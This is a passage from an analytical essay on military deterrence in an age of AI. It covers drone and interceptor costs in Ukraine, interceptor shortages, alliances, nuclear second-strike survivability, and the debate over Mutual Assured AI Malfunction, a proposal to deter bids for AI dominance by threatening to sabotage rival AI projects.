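Cyber defence follows similar principles. Keeping a system physically separate from outside networks (air-gapping) makes it harder to break into, and spare communication links let commanders keep control if one link fails. Fearon adds that the fear of hidden intrusions may discourage war, because a government that suspects its own systems have been compromised will be less confident that a complicated attack would work. That fear would no longer discourage war if AI let one side clear intrusions from its own networks while disabling its enemy's. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

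### What it costs to stop a drone

Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design now built in Russia. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put its price at about $35,000 in *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, though earlier estimates ran from $20,000 to $80,000. An American Patriot interceptor costs more than $3 million. A defender who fires one at a Shahed spends about 85 times as much as the attacker, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026).

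Ukraine has much cheaper ways to stop these drones. Crews shoot many of them down with truck-mounted machine guns, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026). Ukraine also uses interceptor drones that cost $3,000 to $5,000 each. In February 2026, interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones. Even if every sortie used up an interceptor, the interceptors would have cost about $13,000 to $21,000 per drone destroyed, still less than a Shahed.

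That comparison leaves out crews and radar, and about a third of the aircraft in Russia's mass attacks are foam-and-plywood decoys that probably cost far less than a Shahed. Zelensky has put the interceptors' success rate above 60 per cent, and the maker of one model, the Sting, claims 90 per cent, according to Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*. These claims should be treated with caution because, given the sortie figures, they could both be right only if most sorties never reached a target.

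Ukraine's advantage did not last. The Sting can fly at just over 300 km/h, fast enough to catch the first Shaheds, which flew at about 185 km/h. The newest Russian jet-powered drone may reach 1,000 km/h, and a Ukrainian lawmaker says that stopping it will take missiles as well as interceptor drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*). Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). By October, Ukraine had stopped nearly 60 per cent of Geran-4s, one of the jet models, over three months, while it had earlier stopped about 95 per cent of ordinary Shaheds (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*).

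Defences then partly recovered. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that in the last full week of November Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jets and stopped 91 per cent of the other drones. These figures come from Ukraine's own General Staff. Jets made up nearly 60 per cent of the drones launched but almost 80 per cent of those Ukraine failed to stop, which *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) counts as 255 jets and roughly 70 others.

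The attacker's cost for each drone that gets through is the drone's price divided by the share that gets through, so a small change in the interception rate can change that cost a great deal.

| Share of drones stopped | Cost of each $35,000 drone that gets through |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent | $700,000 |
| 90 per cent | $350,000 |
| 77 per cent | about $152,000 |
| 60 per cent | $87,500 |

Jet-powered drones probably cost more than $35,000, so Russia saves less than the lower rows show. But when a defence goes from stopping 95 per cent of drones to 90 per cent, twice as many get through.

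Even a very good defence has not deterred Russia from launching drones at Ukraine. By the end of 2024, about 90 per cent of its Shaheds were failing to reach their targets. They still cost only $350,000 per target hit, compared with about $1 million for the missile with the lowest cost per hit. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* describes Russia as willing to lose more than 75 per cent of its drones to wear down Ukraine's defences. Russia loses little money and no pilot when a drone fails. Air defence can save many lives without persuading an attacker to stop nightly raids like these. Defence is more likely to deter an attack that achieves nothing unless most of it succeeds, such as an invasion across a strait.

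### Running out of interceptors

CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that American forces rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones during the American and Israeli war with Iran, though the Gulf states may have done so early in the war. The Americans mostly used guns and air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each, and saved the Patriots for ballistic missiles, against which no cheap substitute works. This corrects Hindustan Times' *$20,000 drones vs $4 million air-defense*, which in March 2026 described Patriots costing $4 million each being used against $20,000 drones.

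CSIS estimated in July that the United States had still used about 65 per cent of its pre-war stock of Patriot interceptors, Army Times (2026) reports. Between 759 and 827 Patriots were left, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The stock of THAAD interceptors, which hit ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. The Pentagon has not confirmed these estimates.

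More money cannot quickly end the shortage of interceptor missiles. Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the latest Patriot missiles in 2025, while Ukraine alone used about 700 in four winter months, according to Just Security. The US Army has since awarded the company a contract worth up to $58.6 billion, but a missile ordered today takes at least three years to arrive. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that Patriot and THAAD stocks will take three years or more to recover.

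An interception can be worthwhile even when the interceptor costs far more than the weapon it destroys. A $3 million missile is well spent if it saves a power station, and drones killed six American service members in Kuwait even though the defences stopped many others. It matters more whether the defender will run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of weapons. An internal assessment seen by Bloomberg suggested that Qatar's Patriot interceptors would last four days at the rate it was then using them, although Qatar's government said its stocks remained ample.

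### Allies and economic retaliation

Allies can strengthen both kinds of deterrence by contributing air defences and giving the attacker more countries to fear. In the original example, the defender has a 0.5 chance of retaliating. If an ally has an independent 0.6 chance of doing the same harm, the chance that at least one of them retaliates is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8, which is enough to stop the attack. However, allies rarely decide independently, and if one hesitates, the others may too.

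Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each takes only the action it considers necessary. Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, and has never invaded a NATO member. The alliance probably explains part of this difference. But Russia may also have wanted to control Ukraine more than it wanted any NATO country's territory, so the record does not prove that the guarantee works.

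President de Gaulle of France doubted that the United States would risk losing New York to defend Paris, and built French nuclear weapons. Snyder later described how a state may fear that its ally will abandon it or that its ally will drag it into an unwanted war, and how reducing one danger tends to increase the other. For example, a firm promise reassures the weaker partner but may also encourage it to take risks.

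Allies also compete for the same weapons. Eighteen other countries use the Patriot, and about half of each year's production goes to allies and partners. The United States reportedly told Japan that the Iran war might delay 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Switzerland threatened to buy a different air defence system because of similar delays. Cheap defences could ease this competition. Ukraine can make two to three times as many interceptor drones as it needs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026), and could supply its partners. Having something useful to sell also makes a small state a more valuable ally.

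Economic retaliation is slower and less reliable. Western governments threatened severe sanctions before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia invaded anyway. Western parts also got past the sanctions that followed. CSIS cites a study that linked more than 80 per cent of the critical circuit boards and guidance systems in Shahed drones to Western suppliers, often through intermediary companies. Economic threats probably deter best when the attacker depends heavily on the defender's market and has only a modest amount to gain from attacking. Controls on chip exports can add pressure, but they cannot stop an army that is already advancing.

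### The nuclear guarantee

In a 2026 interview with Rodriguez, the policy researcher Nikita Lalwani says nuclear deterrence depends mainly on second-strike capability, because a first strike against a state that can still retaliate would be suicidal. Fearon draws on Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

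Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it has fewer drones. But a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI weapons might lose a distant island or a border dispute.

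Few countries can deter attack with their own nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and most others have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. A government that broke this promise might be attacked before its first bomb was ready. Most countries therefore have to rely on an ally for nuclear protection, which raises de Gaulle's doubts about whether the ally would defend them.

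### Could AI find the hidden weapons?

Second-strike forces survive mainly by hiding. Submarines patrol the deep ocean, and trucks carry missiles through forests and mountains. Even before recent advances in AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making these forces easier to destroy. AI could make them even more vulnerable by combining sonar, satellite images and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale goes further and argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to disarm a nuclear rival.

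An attacker would have to do several difficult things at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists preventing the victim from launching on warning, destroying every submarine within minutes, and finding the mobile launchers that Russia and China can disperse in a crisis. Suppose the victim has eight submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 108 is 0.99¹⁰⁸, or about one in three. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance against each.

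Fearon replied in 2025 that the targeted state would adapt. It could add decoys, choose its submarines' routes at random or hide weapons on the seabed. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could each move theirs into a large lake, beyond the reach of enemy ships. Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine so much uncertain sensor data in the time available.

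Better missile defence might not remove the danger of retaliation either. If 20 warheads survived a first strike and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of stopping them all. Fearon expects the victim to respond with more decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably. The victim could also avoid missile defences by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

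Both calculations assume that failures are independent, an assumption that favours the defender. A cyber attack on the command network could stop many weapons at once. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the Rodriguez interview, describes this as perhaps the most plausible route to a successful first strike. The attack might only need to delay retaliation while other weapons destroyed the launchers and submarines. But an attacker could not test such an attack without risking accidental war, and some states have systems designed to retaliate even if it succeeds. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that near-certainty of success would remain extremely hard to achieve.

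These arguments are more reassuring for large arsenals than for small ones. Britain normally keeps one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an enemy would need to find only that submarine, catch the others in port and block any help from allies. Fearon's claim also applies only to states that have arranged their forces well, and a state that falls behind may need years to do so.

### After New START

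New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Each country can now respond to doubts about its second-strike capability by deploying more warheads, which may alarm the other and China. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball says that all three countries are upgrading their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons, while racing to integrate AI into their nuclear command systems. He worries that leaders will have less time to decide and will trust a machine's analysis too readily, so he wants binding human control over nuclear launches.

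Kimball also warns that autonomous weapons could strike sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. He says India made such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan but gives no details. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case shows only that a nuclear-armed state may take this risk.

Kimball and Fearon disagree less than it may seem. Fearon doubts that a leader would calmly plan a disarming strike, but he thinks small improvements in first-strike capability could make a crisis more dangerous, because each side might fear the other was about to fire. He also accepts that measures to restore a second-strike capability could be costly and risky. SIPRI (2025) adds that fear of being left behind may push states to use more AI in their nuclear forces. On this evidence, AI is more likely to weaken nuclear deterrence by frightening governments into building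 larger arsenals and speeding up launch procedures than by finding all of their submarines.

### Where deterrence gives little protection

A state that avoids AI weapons may still need AI to defend itself against a mass attack like the one Ferguson describes, in which 10,000 drones arrive together. Ukraine faced about 273 drones a day in late November 2026, and in March the commander of one of its best interceptor units said his pilots mostly flew by hand because AI features "sometimes … just aren't working". Human crews with good radar can cope with attacks on that scale, but nobody has tested them against anything close to 10,000 drones at once. A state could limit its reliance on AI weapons, though not end it, by using AI only in short-range interceptors that can hit only other aircraft.

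A neighbour might not trust such a restriction. Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and defence has the advantage. Many of today's weapons are hard to classify as one or the other. Russia has fired S-300 and S-400 air defence missiles at targets on the ground, the American SM-6 interceptor can also sink ships, and some Ukrainian interceptors use the same kind of cheap airframe as attack drones. Missile defences can look especially threatening because they could protect a country that struck first from its victim's weakened retaliation. Fixed shelters and short-range guns are easier to recognise as defensive.

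To punish an attack, the defender must also be able to identify the attacker. Mueller notes that a large missile attack would be obvious, while the source of a cyber attack, sabotage or an assassination might stay hidden. If the defender in the example would retaliate against a known attacker with a probability of 0.8, but has only a 0.4 chance of identifying the attacker, the chance of retaliation falls to 0.32 and the attack is worth about 34. Threats to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance face the same problem, because secrecy makes sabotage easier to carry out but harder to use as a warning.

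Terrorists may have no territory to retaliate against, and some are willing to die, so nuclear submarines can't help against them. Fearon expects AI to pose its greatest physical danger by giving individuals and small groups access to biological and chemical weapons. Denial can still help against such attackers, through vaccines, protective equipment and tighter control of dangerous materials.

Nuclear threats are also a poor answer to small attacks, because few people believe a government would start a nuclear war over a damaged airfield. Snyder argued in 1965 that stability at the nuclear level could even make smaller wars more likely, an idea now called the stability–instability paradox. Recent wars fit his argument. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop Ukraine from attacking targets up to 1,000 miles away, and America's did not stop Iran from firing at American bases. A state that relied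 on nuclear weapons alone would have to either accept many small attacks or make a threat it probably would not carry out.

### Signs that deterrence is weakening

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| More enemy drones or missiles get through | The attacker has found a way past the defences | The attacker has switched to easier targets |
| The defender uses interceptors faster than factories replace them | The attacker can improve its chances by waiting | A short, intense campaign that will soon end |
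| Small attacks become more frequent | The rival doubts that the defender will retaliate | Unknown groups are responsible |
| Allies seek separate deals or their own nuclear weapons | They doubt that help would come | A change of government |
| Nuclear powers disperse their forces or prepare to launch on warning | They fear losing their second-strike capability | A planned exercise |
| A rival's leaders say that time is running out | They think waiting is worse than attacking | A speech for voters at home |

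Several signs together are better evidence than any one alone. Years without an attack are weak evidence that deterrence works, since the rival may never have wanted to attack. Warning signs are most useful when they come early enough for factories to respond. The gap between the number of drones Russia launched and the number Ukraine shot down began to widen in June 2026, but in late October manufacturers still had to put the new interceptors into mass production. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the jet-powered drones.

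## Threatening sabotage to deter a bid for AI dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project because the project could give the rival a decisive strategic advantage. The sabotage could come before any attack, whereas in ordinary deterrence a state threatens to respond to one. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

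### How the threat would work

A state whose rival is close to building superintelligence is in danger whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it might invent weapons that overwhelm every other country, perhaps even those with nuclear arsenals. If it loses control, the AI could threaten everyone, including the rival's own allies. Promises would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A great power would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed, and a government that expects sabotage has a reason not to start the project.

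The response could escalate in steps:

1. espionage, to find out how far the rival has got
2. covert sabotage, which the attacker can deny
3. open cyber attacks on the project
4. physical strikes on data centres, as a last resort
5. wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI

Starting with mild sabotage and escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down at each step. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage is realistic because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies also have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

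Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several measures to keep the standoff stable. States would tell each other in advance which projects would provoke them and how they might respond. They would learn to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services, so that they did not attack data centres that only ran chatbots. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians. They would also avoid protecting these sites so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing a bid. In time, they would accept inspections.

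Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would not deter countries from building most of today's AI weapons, because they can make drone software without the huge data centres that a rival would threaten to sabotage. Only states with strong intelligence services and cyber forces could take part in MAIM directly.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM both as a description of what states will do and as advice on what they should do. *Superintelligence Strategy* states that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, makes the weaker prediction that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. It also says what the United States must make clear to its rivals, and the Center for AI Safety urges policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

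Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs its prediction with its recommendation. A defender of MAIM, commenting below their article, conceded that the paper could have been clearer, then separated the two claims. The prediction is that large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and that states have reasons to exploit this. The recommendation is that states should keep the projects vulnerable, even when new technology makes them easier to hide. A government could accept the prediction and reject the recommendation, because if it expected sabotage, it might well decide to protect its data centres.

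The rest of the debate is mostly about whether the threat would deter anyone. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that represents only its author's views, sets out seven conditions. There must be a red line that a state cannot avoid crossing to reach the forbidden result, and others must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The state making the threat must appear able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh the possible gain, and the rival's leaders must respond to incentives.

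### Seeing a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that intelligence services would struggle to monitor a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Anyone monitoring the United States would have to follow at least a dozen laboratories, some with several sites. Spying could also cause a crisis, because an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it.

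A state can miss a real bid for dominance or see one where none exists. False alarms are likely to be common if real bids are rare. Suppose a state watches 1,000 suspected projects, of which 50 are real bids. If its analysts raise the alarm over 80 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects, they will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

- They detect 40 of the 50 real bids and miss 10.
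- They raise 95 false alarms over the 950 harmless projects.
- Of the 135 alarms, 95 are false, or about 70 per cent.

A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong more than twice as often as right. If it cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, only about 19 per cent of its alarms would be false. It could instead wait for a second, independent warning, which would reduce the share of false alarms to about 23 per cent, but it would then miss 18 of the 50 real bids. In practice the second warning would rarely be independent, because analysts who already suspect a project tend to read new evidence as confirming their suspicion.

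Such errors also happen outside arithmetic. *Beyond the shadow war*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, refers to recent disclosures that an automated military surveillance system mistook a Chinese container ship for a secret carrier of nuclear material.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility. They are right about the race, but a policy of sabotage makes each false alarm more dangerous. The series of steps reduces that danger if a state responds to a doubtful alarm by demanding an explanation. That takes time, and Arnold fears that a breakthrough could come too quickly. A government that thought its rival was days from superintelligence might attack on weak evidence, because it could lose everything by waiting for better evidence.

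### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI's essay objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. It also predicts that developers will approach the line gradually, automating a little more of their research each year, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack. But an earlier line would forbid much ordinary development, because a model that a company builds to write software will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less.

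David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months to years, which would leave time to intervene. They add that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also influence behaviour.

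These examples support vagueness about the response more than vagueness about the offence. If the American grid went down or China invaded Taiwan, everyone would know, and only Washington's response would be in doubt. Under MAIM, two governments could look at the same data centre and disagree about whether an offence had occurred, and no court could settle the dispute as courts do when people disagree about the word "reasonable".

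Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would make the line easier to monitor. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. The state could threaten other targets to get inspections, but that would be blackmail over projects it had no evidence against. The plan is less circular than the essay suggests, because spies can supply some evidence before inspections begin. It is unclear whether they could supply enough, which is the question Arnold raises.

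### How much delay sabotage would buy

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state for long. The state could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites, and a military project might put its computers underground. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games its author had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. There were only a few of these games, and their results depend partly on the organisers' assumptions about sabotage.

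If a rival has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a project and a 60 per cent chance of stopping one it detects, it has a 30 per cent chance of stopping any given project, so 70 per cent would be expected to get through. A government that could rebuild and try again would be even more likely to succeed eventually.

| Chance of detection | Chance of stopping a detected project | Gets through at the first attempt | Gets through in two attempts |
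|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 70% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 55% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 34% |

Whether such odds deter a government depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose success is worth 100, giving up is worth 0 and failure is worth −50. A single attempt with a 70 per cent chance of success then has an expected value of 70 − 15 = 55. Failure would have to be worth less than −233 for the expected value to be negative. If rivals have a 0.9 chance of detecting the attempt and a 0.9 chance of stopping it once detected, its chance of success falls to 19 per cent and its expected value to 19 − 40.5 = −21.5, so the government does better by giving up.

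A state may have little to lose by bidding for AI dominance, even if its rivals sabotage the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as one that halts its project voluntarily. Both lose the project, so a state might as well try. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something besides the project, which would turn deterrence by denial into the more dangerous deterrence by punishment.

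Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a project. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods of development to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what it intended. They also say that MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable. That makes a delay much more valuable, provided that governments use the time to negotiate.

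The war in Ukraine has since shown how badly strikes can damage computing. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's main data centres in four days. Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and many of its online services, had prepared to lose only one of its six centres, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that fire and smoke probably seriously damaged all three of the company's supercomputers. Cleaning them could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

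Those estimates are uncertain because Yandex has revealed little about the damage. Russia's AI industry is also unusually easy to set back. Even before the strikes, it was struggling to get enough chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The United States has many more data centres and much better access to chips, so it could probably recover faster. China, which faces American export controls, might fall somewhere between the two.

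### The danger of war

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This makes the threat of sabotage hard to believe, and a state that tried to make it believable would have to stay ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might also be able to block their attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

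The victim of sabotage could retaliate too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and so not carry out a threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the danger could grow as defences improve, because only missile strikes would be left if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyber attack.

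In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine when a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. According to the newsletter Import AI, they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for supporters of MAIM, because they need leaders to take superintelligence seriously, and leaders who do will find a preventive attack more tempting.

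Hendrycks and Khoja accept that war is a risk but blame the AI race for it. They argue that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. In their view, agreed steps and regular talks would turn a disorganised impulse to attack into something more predictable. This is a reason to prefer MAIM to an unrestrained race, but it does not show that MAIM is safer than a policy that renounces such attacks.

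States have sabotaged dangerous research before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyber attacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea still has a nuclear arsenal. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These cases make covert sabotage of an AI project quite plausible, but none is an example of a state openly destroying the most important research programme of a major nuclear power.

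### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which both sides have a second-strike capability.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake | Progress in research, which may be gradual and hidden |
| When a state responds | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
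| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or destroys a project |
| Chance that it works | Very high between large arsenals | Unknown, and lower if the rival disperses or hides its computers |
| Whether the victim knows who did it | Usually | Yes for a missile strike, often not for covert sabotage |
| What has to survive | Each side's means of retaliation | Each side's ability to see and sabotage the other's projects |
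| Advantage of acting first | Small, if both sides can retaliate | Potentially large, if waiting means defeat |
| Risk that the technology acts by itself | Very low for warheads | Serious for advanced AI |
| Shared understanding | Decades of practice | Very little so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics exaggerate the importance of such differences. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it does not need forces that survive a first strike. They say it does not depend on identifying the saboteur either, because a government may abandon a project it expects to fail, regardless of who sabotages it. They also note that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions did not fully hold.

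The point about identity is only partly right, because the early steps of MAIM are meant to be warnings. Anonymous sabotage is a poor warning, since a company whose systems keep breaking down may blame a supplier or its own engineers.

Mazarr's objection is more serious. Nuclear deterrence became stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on each being ready to do so. A leader with secure submarines can safely wait in a nuclear crisis, but one who believes that a rival is about to achieve superintelligence cannot. The more seriously both sides take the theory, the less time they will think they have. Andreas Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* similarly compares the AI race in general to a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and either may misjudge when to swerve.

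Mazarr would replace mutual sabotage with mutual resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would keep up in AI, watch the other closely, and disperse, hide and protect its own systems so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. One advantage is that a state can start doing this alone. But under Mazarr's plan, the better each country hides its own projects, the less the other can learn about them. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. If it came suddenly, the side that was behind would have little use for the other's promise not to attack, and might break its own.

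### Sabotage as a way to enforce a treaty

Several proposals would combine the threat of sabotage with an international agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to such an agreement. They think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and that fear of sabotage would give them a reason to accept inspections. States would begin with espionage and their own cyber forces, then gradually rely more on agreed checks. Wildeford and Delaney, though sceptical, outline an American-Chinese treaty of this kind that might include common red lines, better verification technology and AI facilities that both countries deliberately leave vulnerable.

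The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a stricter arrangement in 2023. Countries would agree to a moratorium on the most advanced AI development and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if a country outside the agreement defied the moratorium. Because members would set the rule in advance, it would be clearer than under MAIM, where each power decides for itself when a project has become intolerable. But a country that never agreed to the rule might regard the strike as an act of war.

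MIRI's essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in large data centres. Other states could then see a violation sooner and would have longer to respond, but everyone would also have to give up some useful AI.

A treaty would deal with some of the strongest objections to MAIM. It could state the red line, provide evidence from sources other than espionage, and set a procedure for suspected violations, so that a false alarm led to an inspection before anyone considered an attack. But it would not make attacking a great power any safer. The final sanction against such a state would still be the threat of war, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out about the Baruch Plan. Smaller members would also depend on the few countries able to carry out sabotage, and those countries might excuse violations by themselves or their allies.

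### What governments said and did in 2026

If states already reasoned as MAIM predicts, some official would probably have warned that a rival's AI project risked sabotage. The public statements of 2026 are closer to ordinary rivalry. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, but it does not report that he threatened American laboratories in return. That month, President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. His administration had already compared its AI effort to the Manhattan Project in an executive order, as *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026) notes. A president who feared that racing would bring attacks on American data centres would have good reason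 to avoid that comparison.

Secret plans could be different. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably assume that intelligence services spy on foreign AI projects and that cyber forces prepare to disrupt them, since both do such things even when the stakes are low. Those preparations would be consistent with MAIM, but also with plans for an ordinary war.

Iran and Ukraine both attacked data centres this year, but neither claimed to be stopping a bid for superintelligence. Each was already at war with the country it hit or with that country's ally. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the centres supported enemy intelligence activities, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data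 Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centres as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, relaying a Politico report, adds that Ukraine wanted to disrupt military planning and communications.

These attacks make the physical threat more believable and show how carrying it out would harm civilians. Russians lost access to payments, taxis and some court databases. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák, cited by UA.News, explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, thinks the Yandex strikes probably broke international law. A peacetime strike on a company's research computers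 would be even harder to justify, because its purpose would be to prevent a future danger.

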